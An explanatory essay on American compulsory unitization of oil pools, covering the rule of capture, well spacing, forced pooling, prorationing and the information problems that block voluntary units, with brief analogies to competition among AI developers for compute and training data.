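# Compulsory unitization of oil pools, and whether the design could govern AI compute or training data

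## Oil pools, the rule of capture and the race to drain

Compulsory unitization is a procedure in American oil and gas law in which a state regulator orders the owners of an underground oil pool to run it as a single operation. One firm is in charge, a formula divides costs and revenue, and the order binds even owners who opposed it. Most oil-producing states have such a law. In a 2015 law review article, *Unitization*, Kramer found only two major producing states without one, Pennsylvania and Texas.

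Legislatures passed compulsory unitization laws because the ordinary rules of property work badly for oil. A pool is one connected underground body of oil or gas, so drawing from one well affects the others. In the United States, a single pool often lies beneath dozens or hundreds of separately owned tracts. Each owner does better by draining the pool before the neighbours do, but together they end up with less oil and higher costs than necessary. Whether a similar order could govern AI chips or training data depends on how far those resources share the physical and legal features that cause this problem in oil pools.

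### How oil moves through rock

In an oil pool, the oil sits in small gaps inside rock, roughly as water sits in a sponge, though the gaps take up far less of the volume. The Kelly-Snyder field in Scurry County, Texas, is a useful example because engineers have documented its early years thoroughly. *Life After Waterflooding* (Raines), a 2003 history from the company then operating most of the field, reports that the gaps there average about 7.6 percent of the limestone. The gaps connect, so fluid can travel through the rock. A cap of shale stops the oil from rising, and water lies beneath the oil. When the field was discovered, the fluids in the rock were under a pressure of 3,122 pounds per square inch (psi), more than two hundred times that of the atmosphere.

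A well lowers the pressure in the rock around it, and oil flows towards it from all sides, regardless of the property lines above. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, classify oil fields by whether gravity, water or gas drives the oil. In a water-driven field, water presses in from below or from the edges and fills the space the oil has left. In a gas-driven field, the gas expands as the pressure falls and pushes the oil along.

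Rapid production does the most damage in gas-driven fields. At high pressure the gas stays dissolved in the oil, like carbon dioxide in a sealed bottle of soda water, and oil with gas in it is thin and flows easily. If the pressure falls below a level called the bubble point, the gas starts to come out of solution. Gas is lighter than oil and travels through rock more quickly, so it reaches the wells first, and the pool loses more of its driving force with each barrel produced. The remaining oil is thicker and needs more pressure to move, but less pressure is available, so some of it will never come out. The owners can recover part of the rest by pumping, or by injecting water or gas to push it, but each of those barrels costs much more than if they had kept the pressure up.

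Gas condensate fields fail in a different way. Their valuable liquids start out as vapour, and when the pressure drops they condense and block the pores near the well. Libecap and Wiggins quote a 1962 trade journal warning that once this happened in one such field, Knox-Bromide, there would be no practical way to unclog the rock.

The race to drain can damage a field quickly, as it did at Kelly-Snyder. Standard Oil of Texas found the oil-bearing reef late in 1948, and by the end of that year four wells reached it. A year later there were 311 producing wells along the reef, which also runs under two neighbouring fields, and in 1950 alone the owners added 1,305 more. Raines calculates that about 151 rigs were drilling on an average day. Some leases covered only 2.5 acres, and some wells stood 280 feet apart. Many operators put their wells in the corners of their leases, next to the neighbours,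 and left the middle empty, a layout that makes sense only as a way to get oil before someone else does. According to local lore, people in the town of Snyder could read a newspaper on the back porch at midnight by the light of the gas flares.

By 1952 the pressure had fallen 46 percent, to 1,675 psi, according to figures Libecap and Wiggins took from that year's trade press. They date the start of the fall to 1947, which cannot be right because the field was found late in 1948, so the owners used up nearly half the pressure in four years at most. Over the same period the gas that came up with each barrel of oil rose from 870 to 1,163 cubic feet, a sign that gas was coming out of solution. Raines gives a slightly lower final pressure, 1,650 psi, and puts it 150 psi below the bubble point. At that level engineers expected to recover only 18 to 24 percent of the oil. The main part of the field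 held some 2.8 billion barrels, so they expected to leave more than 2 billion in the ground. The race did not cause all of that loss, since even a well-run pool yields only part of its oil. But drilling more wells was no longer raising output. By the end of 1952 yearly output along the reef had dropped by two million barrels, although the owners had added another hundred wells. In 1953 the owners formed a voluntary unit and began planning to inject water to restore the pressure.

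### Who owns what

In many countries the state owns the oil underground, but in the United States much of it belongs to private landowners. A person who buys a farm there usually buys the minerals below it too, unless an earlier owner sold them separately. Few farmers can drill an oil well, so the landowner signs a lease with an oil company, which typically pays a bonus on signing, a yearly rent until production starts, and then a royalty.

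The royalty interest is a share of production, free of production costs, which the landowner usually keeps. The traditional rate was one-eighth, but today it is often higher. The company holds the working interest, which means it drills, pays the costs and keeps what is left after the royalty. A lease normally runs for a fixed number of years and continues after that only while oil or gas is being produced, so a company that does not produce any by then loses its rights. At Kelly-Snyder, 81 separate operators developed what later became the main unit, on behalf of more than 2,500 royalty owners.

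The landowner's interests differ somewhat from the company's. A royalty owner pays nothing towards a new well, and so gains from any well that brings up more oil on the tract, even one that costs more than the oil is worth. Royalty owners have some legal means to press for more wells, because courts read into the lease a duty on the company to prevent drainage by the neighbours. Kramer describes a 1995 federal case, *Fransen v. Conoco*, in which landowners sued their own lessee for opposing an additional well. They lost because, in the court's view, the older rule they relied on no longer applied once Oklahoma's regulator had taken on the task of protecting each owner's fair share.

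### Where the rule of capture came from

That older rule is the rule of capture, under which oil belongs to whoever brings it up on their own land, even if it flowed from under a neighbour's. Judges developed it case by case in the nineteenth century, with little knowledge of geology. Pierce (2009), in *Minimizing the Environmental Impact of Oil and Gas Development*, traces it to a belief that oil ran in underground streams and that anyone who failed to seize it at once would lose it for ever. He illustrates this belief with the Kentucky case *Hail v. Reed* (1854). If the belief had been true, the rule would have done little harm, because landowners could not have saved the oil by leaving it in the ground.

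American judges deciding oil and gas cases could draw on English law, which let a landowner pump groundwater without liability to the neighbours, and on the law of hunting. In *Westmoreland & Cambria Natural Gas Co. v. De Witt* (1889) the Pennsylvania Supreme Court classed oil and gas with wild animals because both could escape "without the volition of the owner". A landowner owned the gas while it lay under the land, but once a neighbour's well drew it away, the court said, "it is no longer yours, but his". The US Supreme Court repeated the idea in *Brown v. Spilman* (1895).

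In *Hague v. Wheeler* (1893), the Pennsylvania court extended the rule of capture, holding that an owner could do as he pleased with gas he had captured, even waste it. Three owners had drilled into the same gas deposit, and one of them, who had no buyer, left his well open and let the gas escape. The other two sued and lost.

The fullest early defence of the rule is in the Ohio Supreme Court's 1897 decision in *Kelley v. Ohio Oil Co*. Quimbee's published case summary, *Kelly v. Ohio Oil Co*, gives the facts. Ohio Oil held large tracts all around one man's land and placed its wells 25 feet from his boundary. The plaintiff, who held the right to the oil under that land, claimed that the company had put them there to take it. The court held that the company's motive didn't matter, because drilling on one's own land is lawful and a lawful act stays lawful whatever the motive. "Whatever gets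 into the well, belongs to the owner of the well", wherever it came from. The court also reasoned that nobody could say for certain where the oil in a given well had started out, and that no court should limit a man's use of his own land based on a guess. Both sides could drill along the line, and the court thought that an "ample and sufficient remedy" for the plaintiff.

Ten years later, in *Barnard v. Monongahela Natural Gas Co.*, a Pennsylvania court asked what a neighbour could do about such drainage and answered, "Nothing; only go and do likewise." The judges conceded that this might not be the best rule. An owner whose neighbour drills just across the boundary cannot stop the well or claim for the lost oil, and can only drill another well opposite it. Lawyers call this the offset drilling rule. The pool then has two wells where one might have been enough.

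Courts made some exceptions to the rule of capture. In 1903 Kentucky's highest court ruled against a gas company that had lowered the pressure in a rival's wells by burning 90 million cubic feet of gas to make $12 worth of lampblack, a soot pigment. In 1948 the Texas Supreme Court held a driller liable for negligently causing a blowout that lost a large quantity of the neighbours' gas. These exceptions cover only waste and carelessness, so they don't protect an owner from a competent neighbour who drills many wells close to the property line and sells every barrel.

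The argument from ignorance has weakened since 1897, because engineers can now estimate how far a well drains, and companies routinely split royalties on that basis. But in *Briggs v. Southwestern Energy* (2020), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania confirmed that the rule still protects a company that fractures shale to release gas, so long as nothing physically crosses into the neighbour's land. Justice Dougherty, who agreed with that holding and dissented in part, doubted that the old advice to go and do likewise was still worth much, because fracturing is too expensive and specialised for many ordinary landowners. The company held leases on three sides of the plaintiffs' land and had let its lease with the plaintiffs lapse.

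### Common pools and lost rent

Economists class oil in a divided pool as a common-pool resource, which means that it is hard to exclude users and that what one user takes leaves less for the rest. A barrel that one owner lifts is gone for the others, and an owner can keep the neighbours from the oil only by lifting it first. Fish in the open sea are the classic example of such a resource. Other kinds of goods lack one or both of these traits. A loaf of bread is a private good, because the baker can refuse to hand it over and once someone has eaten it nobody else can. A film in a half-empty cinema is a club good, because the cinema can keep people out but one more viewer takes nothing from the others. Free-to-air television is a public good, because a household that owns a set can't be shut out and its viewing takes nothing from anyone else.

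These two traits belong to the resource, whereas the rule of capture is a legal choice that courts or legislatures could have made differently. The rule adds a powerful incentive to drill. As Pierce explains, an owner without a well gets no property at all, so the owner compares the return on a new well with zero. The harm from the well falls mostly on everyone else above the pool, so a well can be worth drilling for the person who pays for it and still leave the group poorer.

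The group loses rent, which is the value of the oil beyond what it costs to find and lift. Rent dissipation is the loss of a resource's net value through a race to take it, by extra cost or by lost output. Balthrop (2012), in *Oil and Gas Production*, a dissertation on Texas and Oklahoma wells, describes the loss in more detail. Fast extraction damages the reservoir, so less oil comes up in total. Owners also spend money on wells and storage tanks that the pool does not need, and they sell early, when waiting for a better price might have been more profitable. Some owners also lose oil to others, which is unfair to them but by itself only transfers value between owners.

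Unnecessary wells can be very costly. Libecap and Wiggins cite an estimate by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, that by 1937 such wells had cost more than $200 million in the East Texas field alone. They also point out that in 1980 the United States had 88 percent of the world's active oil wells but 14 percent of its production. The average American well produced 16 barrels a day, compared with 71 in Canada and 13,124 in Saudi Arabia. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of unnecessary drilling, because American fields were older on the whole and old wells yield little even when they are well placed.

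Balthrop, drawing on work by the economist Martin Weitzman, argues that landowners lose from the race, while drilling crews and rig operators gain from the money spent on surplus wells. That spending is still a cost to society, because the same labour and steel could have made something useful. But the gains to crews and operators help explain why a wasteful system can have supporters.

How much of the rent is lost depends on how many people can join the race. H. Scott Gordon showed in 1954 that boats keep entering a fishing ground open to all until the average boat just covers its costs and the ground yields no profit. Only people with rights to land above an oil pool can join the race for it, and a race among a few of them usually destroys only part of the value.

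### Two leases over one pool

An invented example shows why owners who share a pool keep drilling. Two owners each hold a lease over half of the same pool. Oil nets $50 a barrel before the cost of wells, and each well costs $10 million. Each owner can drill either two wells or six, and each owner's share of the oil equals its share of the wells.

Suppose both owners drill two wells. They recover 10 million barrels, worth $500 million, and each takes half. After paying $20 million for wells, each keeps $230 million. Now suppose one owner drills six wells and the other still drills two. The faster drainage lowers the pressure, and the pool yields only 9 million barrels, worth $450 million. The owner with six of the eight wells draws 75 percent of the oil, worth $337.5 million, and keeps $277.5 million after paying for the wells. The other owner gets $112.5 million of oil and keeps $92.5 million.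 If both drill six wells, the pool yields 7 million barrels. Each owner takes $175 million of oil, pays $60 million for wells and keeps $115 million.

| Profit in $ millions (first owner, second owner) | Second owner drills 2 | Second owner drills 6 |
|---|---|---|
| First owner drills 2 | 230, 230 | 92.5, 277.5 |
| First owner drills 6 | 277.5, 92.5 | 115, 115 |

If the neighbour drills two wells, the first owner gets $277.5 million from six wells and $230 million from two, a difference of $47.5 million. If the neighbour drills six, the first owner gets $115 million from six wells and $92.5 million from two, a difference of $22.5 million. The first owner therefore does better with six wells whatever the neighbour does, and has reason to drill them even without thinking badly of the neighbour. The second owner faces the same figures, so both drill six, and each ends up with half of what they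 would have had at two wells each.

Together they could have kept $460 million, but they keep only $230 million. They lose $150 million because 3 million barrels of oil stay in the rock, and they spend the other $80 million on eight wells that the pool did not need. Neither gains anything from the other, because the oil is split evenly between them, as it would have been at the start.

In the middle case, an owner who goes from two wells to six while the neighbour holds back gains $87.5 million worth of oil, and the neighbour loses $137.5 million worth. The $50 million difference is the value of the million barrels that nobody recovers. Someone who owned both leases would not drill the extra wells, because they would bear that loss themselves. An owner of only one lease drills because the $87.5 million gain exceeds the $40 million spent on wells.

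Royalties do not solve this problem. If each company owes its landowner one-eighth of the oil revenue, it is still better off drilling six wells than two, by about $36.6 million against a slow neighbour and $14.7 million against a fast one. The landowner also gains in both cases and pays for none of the wells. Real pools are more complicated, with dozens of operators, uneven rock and uncertainty about how much oil there is. States later limited how closely and how fast owners could drill, which slowed the race but did not remove the reason for it.

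AI developers might seem to be in a similar position. They train and run their models on compute, which is processing capacity provided mostly by specialised chips in data centres. The models learn from training data, such as text and images. Chipmakers can produce only so many advanced chips in a year, so a developer that orders early and heavily leaves fewer for its rivals, and it may order more than it needs for fear of finding none left. Much training text comes from the same public web. A developer that holds back from copying it gains little if the others go ahead, and site owners may have closed their pages by the time it changes its mind. On this view, a developer that shows restraint is like the owner with two wells beside a neighbour with six.

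## Limits on drilling that stop short of a single unit

States tried milder remedies before they ordered the unitization of whole pools, and they still use most of them. A regulator can forbid waste, set a minimum distance between wells, require owners of small tracts to share a well, or cap each well's production. Under all of these rules, the pool still has several operators, and each sells its own oil. Unitization puts the pool under a single operator and divides the revenue among the owners, so no owner gains by extracting a particular barrel first.

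### Correlative rights

The doctrine of correlative rights limits the rule of capture. Each owner has a right to a fair chance at a fair share of the pool, and a duty not to harm the others' shares. Judges enforced part of that duty themselves, as Kentucky's highest court did against the lampblack maker. Legislatures wanted to go further, but a law restricting an owner's wells might amount to taking property without paying for it.

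The test case came from Indiana, where an 1893 statute gave anyone who struck gas two days to stop it escaping into the air. The Ohio Oil Company, which had won the *Kelley* case in Ohio, drilled for oil near Alexandria, Indiana, and let the gas from its wells escape for months. It had no means of selling the gas. It said that the escaping gas lifted the oil and that no known machinery could produce the oil with the gas shut in. Towns across the region heated their houses with gas from the same rock. The state won an injunction, and the company appealed.

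In *Ohio Oil Company v. Indiana (No. 1)* (1900), the U.S. Supreme Court found the company's argument self-defeating. If owners have no property in gas until it comes up the well, the statute took nothing from the company, and if they do have some, so do their neighbours, whose property the state may protect. The Court also limited the old comparison with wild animals. The public owns wild game, so a state may ban hunting outright, but only the people with land above a pool may drill into it, and a state cannot abolish that right without paying. Because these owners have a "co-equal right" to a common source, and one of them could leave the rest with nothing, the legislature could prevent waste and also secure "a just distribution" among them. The Indiana statute dealt only with waste, so the Court did not need to recognise the second power, but doing so opened the way to dividing a pool's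 output by law.

The doctrine alone would not change the outcome in the two-lease example. Each owner drills six wells and sells every barrel without spilling oil or blowing off gas, so a judge has little ground for stopping them unless a statute or order fixes their shares.

### Well spacing

A spacing rule sets a minimum distance between wells or a minimum acreage for each well. Louisiana's 1940 statute, which the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Hunter Co. v. McHugh* (1943), set the drilling unit at the largest area that one well could drain efficiently and at reasonable cost. That area depends on the rock and on what flows through it. *Reexamining Nesbitt* (Barnes, Barnes and Nicks, 2024) gives Oklahoma's traditional limits as 40 acres for oil less than 4,000 feet down and 80 acres for deeper oil. A gas well can need 320 acres.

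A limit of two wells per lease would end the race in the two-lease example, because drilling is the only way to compete there, and each owner would keep $230 million. Real owners can also compete on speed. An owner with two wells can open the valves wide, install pumps, and put both wells as near the boundary as the rule allows. Spacing saves the cost of surplus wells but doesn't by itself maintain the pool's pressure.

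A minimum drilling unit also creates a problem for anyone whose land is smaller than the unit. The owner of a house lot inside a 320-acre unit can't drill, while a neighbour's well drains the gas from under the house. A state can let the owner drill anyway or give the owner a share in that well.

### Forced pooling in Oklahoma

Forced pooling, a state order that joins small tracts into one drilling unit, usually for a single well, gives the owner that share. *Small Tract Owners and Shale Gas Drilling in Texas* (Duruigbo, 2018) traces it to city ordinances of the 1920s and dates the first statewide laws, in Oklahoma and New Mexico, to 1935. Companies resisted pooling. In the *Hunter* case, a company with 190 acres, a finished well and its own pipeline objected when Louisiana set 320-acre units and required it to account to the neighbours for their gas. Louisiana's highest court upheld the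 order but let the company recover the neighbours' share of the costs from the proceeds. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the company's appeal.

Oklahoma permits one initial well in each unit, so a company that wants to drill needs every other owner either to share the cost or to lease. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state regulator, explains in *Pooling Order Information* (2022) that without forced pooling a single refusal could block the well. Anyone with the right to drill may apply for a pooling order, however small their holding. The applicant must first make a good-faith effort to reach agreement and notify the other owners at least fifteen days before a hearing. At the hearing, an administrative law judge looks at what companies paid for leases in the unit and the eight units around it over the past year, and sets a fair price.

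The order then gives each owner who has not signed 20 days to choose. The owner can pay a share of the drilling cost and receive the same share of the working interest, or take a cash bonus and a royalty. *The Pooling Process in Oklahoma*, a set of public slides from the Oklahoma Corporation Commission, lists typical options: a one-eighth royalty with $1,000 an acre, three-sixteenths with $750, one-fifth with $500, or one-quarter with no cash. If a well costs $8 million, an owner with 10 acres in a 640-acre unit can pay $125,000 for 1/64 of the working interest, or accept $10,000 and 1/512 of the revenue. An owner who doesn't answer gets the smallest royalty and the largest bonus. No owner under the order can choose to leave the oil in the ground, although the order cannot cover state-owned minerals or certain Native American ones.

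Many other states also let an owner refuse to pay up front. The other owners cover the refuser's share of the cost, then recover it, plus a penalty, out of production. Similar arrangements have almost vanished from Oklahoma. Barnes and colleagues complain that companies there now often mail owners a bare proposal with the same terms that the order would impose, leaving owners little to negotiate.

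Horizontal wells, which turn sideways underground and run through the oil-bearing rock, often for a mile or more, have led to units as large as 1,280 acres, or two square miles. When a well crosses two units, the owners split costs and royalties according to the length of producing pipe in each. Timing also matters more, because the first well lowers the pressure around it, and later wells alongside then fracture the rock less effectively and draw oil away from the first. Companies therefore recover more if they drill all the wells in a unit together. The Commission used to favour the operator with the largest share, but Barnes and colleagues argue that it should favour the one whose plan leaves the least oil behind. Owners also have more at stake in the 20-day choice. Since a court decision in the 1980s, an order has covered the whole unit, so an owner who declines the first well has no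 right to join the later ones.

Within its boundaries, a pooled unit of this size is much like a unitized pool, with one operator and shared costs. But a pool can extend under many such units, whose operators still compete. In the two-lease example there would be nothing to pool, since each lease has room for its own wells. If ten families owned one of the leases, an order could give them a common operator, but that operator would face the same choice between two wells and six.

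### Prorationing

Prorationing is a state cap on how much each well or field may produce. Oklahoma's 1915 conservation law counted output beyond market demand as waste, which allowed regulators to order cuts even where nobody spilled oil. *Oil and Gas Legislation in Oklahoma* (Rodgers 1931) describes the first statewide plan, of September 1928. The state commission put demand for Oklahoma's oil at about 700,000 barrels a day and allotted 425,000 of that to the most productive new fields. A field with a tenth of those fields' combined capacity was allowed 42,500 barrels a day. If its wells could produce 85,000, each lease was limited to half its capacity.

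The Champlin Refining Company sued over Oklahoma's production quotas, which held its wells in the Oklahoma City field to about 6 percent of capacity even though it had a refinery, pipelines and tanks and could use every barrel it lifted. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the quotas in *Champlin Refining Co. v. Corporation Commission* (1932). If Champlin had produced at full flow, it would have wasted the gas pressure, and its neighbours would have had to produce at full flow too in self-defence, many of them with nowhere to put the oil. In 1941 the Court called the daily limits on the East Texas field "incontestably valid".

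Whether a production cap stops surplus drilling depends on how the regulator divides the allowed output. Suppose the regulator limits the pool in the two-lease example to a rate slow enough to recover all 10 million barrels, however many wells there are. If every well gets the same quota, an owner who drills six wells against a neighbour's two gets three-quarters of the oil and keeps $315 million, compared with $230 million from two wells. That is a gain of $85 million, compared with $47.5 million without the cap. Both owners therefore drill six wells and keep $190 million each. The cap has saved 3 million barrels, but the owners still waste $80 million on eight unnecessary wells. If the regulator divides the quota by acreage instead, each owner gets half the oil however many wells they drill, so neither has a reason to drill a third.

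Even with an acreage quota, nobody manages the reservoir as a whole. In the Bammel gas field in Texas, one owner with about 95 percent of the reserves was extracting valuable liquids from the gas and returning the dry gas to the reservoir, while a neighbour with 4 percent was selling gas to Houston. The larger owner was drawing liquids from under the neighbour's land, and the neighbour was drawing gas from under the larger owner's. A court told the regulator to work out fair quotas for both substances, a problem that would not have arisen under a single operator.

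### Quotas as a bargain among rivals

Regulators often chose per-well quotas, even though acreage quotas avoid surplus wells. In *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, which covers five large fields in Oklahoma and Texas from 1926 to 1935, Libecap and Wiggins (1984) explain the choice as a concession that large firms made to get small ones to accept a limit on total output. A firm with a small lease has little oil of its own and depends on oil that drains from its neighbors' land, so it loses from any rule that fixes its share by acreage. Under a per-well quota, it can still enlarge its share by drilling.

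Agreement depended on how few firms controlled the field. The table measures this as the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same concentration of ownership.

| Field | Equivalent number of equal firms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Private agreement within two months; all firms complied |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Private agreement within a month; state quotas needed later |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | No private agreement; firms complied with state quotas |
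| Seminole | 14.0 | No private agreement; firms complied with state quotas |
| East Texas | 64.6 | No private agreement; firms defied state quotas |

Five fields are too few to fix exact thresholds, but the order is consistent, and neither drilling cost nor field size explains it. The quota rule also affected drilling within a single field, Yates. The firms there shared output by acreage until the state based half of each quota on wells, after which they drilled 51 new wells for $750,000.

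In September 1931 the regulator allowed each well in the East Texas field 225 barrels a day. Firms drilled about 110 wells a week, and by December 1932 the allowance had fallen to 37 barrels. Texas law guaranteed 40 barrels to high-cost wells that needed pumps, so firms spent $3,500 a well to put pumps on wells that flowed without them. The small firms fought the quotas in court or ignored them, and the governor twice closed the field under martial law. A congressional inquiry later counted 23,000 unnecessary wells in the field, which cost about $600 million at $26,000 each.

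Libecap and Wiggins still judge prorationing a partial success. They cite a comparison of twenty fields in which output after fifteen years was 8.6 percent of its peak in the older, unregulated fields and 73.9 percent in the regulated ones. That comparison overstates the benefit of the quotas, because a cap lowers the peak. The economist Morris Adelman estimated that prorationing added $4 billion a year to production costs.

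### The price objection

Critics suspected that the quotas were meant to keep oil prices high, and producers had a motive to want that. According to Rodgers, Oklahoma's output rose from 179 million barrels in 1926 to 277 million in 1927, yet its producers took in $50 million less. When the state's highest court upheld the quotas in 1930, one judge dissented, arguing that they were meant to maintain prices, and Rodgers agreed.

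In *Champlin* the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a finding that the orders had neither the purpose nor the effect of fixing prices. Crude had fallen from over two dollars a barrel to 35 cents while they were in force, and the regulator had let each pool produce all that the market demanded. But the price might have fallen further without quotas, and because demand depends on price, a cap set at what buyers want today helps to hold today's price. Libecap and Wiggins leave price effects out of their model. The support they found among large firms is consistent with either conservation or price support as the motive, because large firms gain from slower drainage and from higher oil prices. The Yates operators had a private agreement that was working, but they asked Texas to enforce it because they feared antitrust prosecution. Any agreement among AI developers to cap the capability of their models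 carries the same risk.

### Small tracts with large quotas

Texas had no statewide forced pooling law before 1965, so it protected small owners with exceptions to its spacing rule, Rule 37. The owner of a lot too small for a well under the rule could get a permit to drill anyway, to avoid losing the oil or gas beneath it. Only lots carved out after the rule took effect did not qualify. Per-well production quotas made these permits very valuable.

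In the Normanna gas field, where one well could drain 320 acres, a firm drilled on a town lot of three-tenths of an acre. The regulator divided a third of the field's quota equally among the wells and the rest by acreage. Experts for the larger owners valued the gas under the lot at $7,000 and the gas its well would produce over twenty years at $2.5 million. The firm's experts offered no estimate, saying that nobody knew enough to make one. The Texas Supreme Court struck down the formula in *Atlantic Refining Co. v. Railroad Com'n of Texas* (1961), holding that each owner should have an opportunity to produce a fair share of the gas and that the formula did not come close to providing it.

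A year later the court did the same for the Port Acres field in *Halbouty v. Railroad Commission* (1962). By the small owners' own evidence, 22 wells on tiny tracts, with 1.77 percent of the gas-bearing sand, would recover 20.46 percent of the gas. The state's lawyers argued that an owner entitled to one well was also entitled to drain enough gas from the neighbours to make that well pay. The court found no support for this argument in the law.

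The Port Acres figures also show that a unit would have hurt the landowner far more than the driller. Under the quota, a one-acre lot would bring in $407,501, of which $361,674 would go to drilling, operation and royalties. Its share of the sand would have brought in only $50,867. In a unit that divided revenue by sand, the driller would have paid only a small fraction of the cost of a well and made almost as much profit as under the quota. The landowner's income, from a one-eighth royalty, would have fallen from about $51,000 to about $6,400. At Normanna, where the quota was worth some 350 times the gas in place, both the driller and the landowner had good reason to oppose a unit.

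After these decisions the regulator began to drop per-well quotas, as the Texas Supreme Court noted in *Pickens v. Railroad Commission* (1965). The owner of a tiny lot could no longer recover the cost of a well, and a neighbour could drain the lot without paying the owner. Hargrove's *The Mineral Interest Pooling Act* (2025) describes the Texas pooling law of 1965 as a direct response to *Normanna*. Most people in the industry understood the law as a way for small owners to force their way into a neighbour's well, until the regulator let a company use it in 2008 to bring in owners who had refused.

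Rule 37 exceptions can now also work against small owners. In the Barnett Shale around Fort Worth, a gas well must normally stay at least 330 feet from land the company hasn't leased, but the regulator can shorten that distance, without a hearing if nobody protests. Duruigbo concludes that small owners would do better under a stronger forced pooling law, which would at least pay them. In 2013 Duruigbo interviewed about a dozen homeowners from the area as a group, and most disagreed, resenting the loss of their power to hold out for better terms.

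## Why owners fail to agree on a unit by themselves

Owners can form a unit by contract, without a state order, and they have good reason to. In the two-lease example, cooperation doubles what the owners keep, from $230 million to $460 million, so even a lopsided split could leave both better off. For real fields, the trade journal *Oil Weekly* estimated in the 1940s that unitizing a gas-driven field early would yield two to five times as much oil as unrestrained drilling.

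Yet most owners did not sign. In 1975, fieldwide units, which cover an entire pool, produced only a fifth of the oil in Texas, where a unit bound only the owners who agreed to it. Those who did sign usually signed late, after the race had done much of its damage. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, traced the failure to imperfect information. Each firm knows things about its own lease that the others cannot check, so the firms disagree about what each lease is worth. In a companion paper that year, Libecap and Wiggins expanded the argument and compared how often owners formed units under three sets of rules.

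### One division for the life of the pool

Before a unit starts, its owners must agree on each tract's participation factor, the fixed percentage of production credited to it. Libecap and Wiggins found that between 1948 and 1975, owners in Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming did not revise these percentages after seeing the unit's output.

Before a pool is unitized, the oil from a lease's own wells gives some indication of what the lease is worth. Afterward, the lease's output is a poor guide, because the unit operator plugs many wells, turns others into injection wells and relies on whichever wells best serve the pool as a whole. Oil that lay under one lease comes up on another. After a few years nobody can work out how much a given lease would have produced without the unit, so an owner cannot prove that its percentage was too low. An error in the percentage lasts as long as the unit does, often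 twenty years or more.

Owners in the North Sea often revise their shares. *Who Owns the Oil?*, an article in the industry magazine GEO ExPro, says many agreements there provide for "redetermination", a recalculation at a set date or after new drilling. The parties usually divide the field by how much oil and gas each side's rock contains, which new wells and surveys can clarify, so they don't have to trace individual barrels. But each side may have a team of specialists work on its case for months or years, and in a large field one percentage point can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the Balmoral field, the party that won a larger share went to court to challenge the result, because oil prices were low and a larger share meant paying more of the development costs. Some owners have since chosen to fix their shares permanently, as those of the Armada gas fields did in 1994. Permanent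 shares are therefore partly a choice, which spares owners from repeating the argument.

### What a firm knows about its own lease

Some facts about a lease are easy to check, such as the number of wells on it and the oil it has produced. Its value also depends on conditions underground: how much oil lies under the lease, how easily the oil flows, how much pressure remains and how much oil is moving to or from neighbouring leases. A well gives direct evidence only about the rock close to it. Engineers have to estimate what lies between the wells, and their estimates depend on the method they use.

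In talks over the Prentice field in West Texas, the firms' estimates of porosity, the fraction of the rock made up of gaps, differed by 60 to 100 percent. Because the oil a rock can hold is proportional to its porosity, one engineer could have estimated room for 10 million barrels on a lease where another estimated 16 or 20 million. Such differences helped to delay agreement on the Prentice unit for nine years. Porosity is one of the simpler quantities to estimate because it hardly changes. The amount of oil a lease can still yield is harder to estimate because it depends on what every other owner does.

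Outsiders also have reason to doubt a firm's records. A lease's output can fall because the oil is running out or because the firm has neglected its pumps. The firm's engineers know which, but the firm would blame neglected pumps in either case, since that explanation earns it a larger share of the unit.

Pools that contain both oil and gas are even harder to divide. One owner may have mostly gas and another mostly oil, and the value of the gas depends on whether the operator sells it or pumps it back down to push out more oil. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool*, argue that voluntary units may be unable to prevent losses in such fields.

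### Why an owner waits

Suppose the two owners in the example, A and B, discuss a unit worth $460 million. Engineers working from shared data put B's lease at 40 percent of the total, so B would get $184 million, well above the $115 million it would make from the race. But B's own engineers think the lease is worth half, and B expects a few more years of production to prove them right. If the delay reduces the unit's value by 10 percent, to $414 million, half would be $207 million. B expects to gain $23 million by waiting, so it waits. If B is right, A's share drops from $276 million to $207 million, and the two owners together lose $46 million.

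Waiting can be the better bet for B even if it isn't sure its engineers are right, because it still gets 40 percent of the smaller total, or $165.6 million, if the evidence goes against it. B does better on average by waiting if its chance of winning half is more than four in nine, as B judges it.

A could try to pay B to sign now. A payment of $23 million would match what B expects from waiting, and A would still have $253 million. But A cannot tell whether B's engineers have really found anything, and B has reason to ask for the money either way. In a pool with fifty owners, one such payment would encourage the other forty-nine to announce good news about their own leases. An owner with no private evidence may also refuse to sign in order to extract a concession, and the other owners find it hard to tell this kind of holdout from one who has evidence.

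A firm that privately thinks its offered share is too generous signs at once, so the owners who stay out are mostly those who think the formula undervalues them. Winning them over would mean cutting another owner's share. Libecap and Wiggins expect these holdouts to own the richest, longest-lived leases, because estimates for those leases have the most room for error.

A firm with large holdings in the field has less reason to wait. Suppose B also owned half of A's lease. The offer would then give B 70 percent of the unit, or $322 million. Waiting might raise its share to 75 percent, but the unit would by then be worth only $414 million and B's share $310.5 million, so B would sign. The most likely holdout is therefore a small firm with one very good lease, because it would bear little of the damage that its delay does to the pool. Small firms in Texas also insisted that any unit preserve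 the advantage that state quotas and drilling permits had given them.

Owners can form a unit without a holdout, but the members of a partial unit still compete for oil with the owners outside it. Efforts to unitize the whole Slaughter field in West Texas failed, and the owners ended up with 28 separate units and operating areas. They drilled about 427 water injection wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing them, at a cost of some $156 million. A single unit would have needed none of these wells. A trade journal estimated in 1957 that fully unitized fields recover 44 percent of their oil and partly unitized ones 39 percent.

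The number of owners may matter less than the differences between them. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons* compares Libecap's work with Elinor Ostrom's studies of how groups manage shared resources, and reports no consensus among researchers on whether larger groups do worse. Some of the Spanish irrigation communities that Ostrom studied governed themselves with more than ten thousand members, but those members had much in common. Owners above an oil pool often have very different leases, and each will sign only if they expect to make at least as much with the unit as without it.

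### Agreeing before anyone drills

A firm has less reason to hold out if it doesn't yet know whether its lease is good. Before drilling, one acre looks much like any other, and firms will accept shares based on acreage because none of them can tell whom that favours. Libecap and Wiggins call this bargaining behind a "veil of ignorance", John Rawls's phrase for choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. If A and B had equal acreage and negotiated at this stage, each could expect $230 million from an even split, twice what the race would bring, and neither would have evidence for a larger share.

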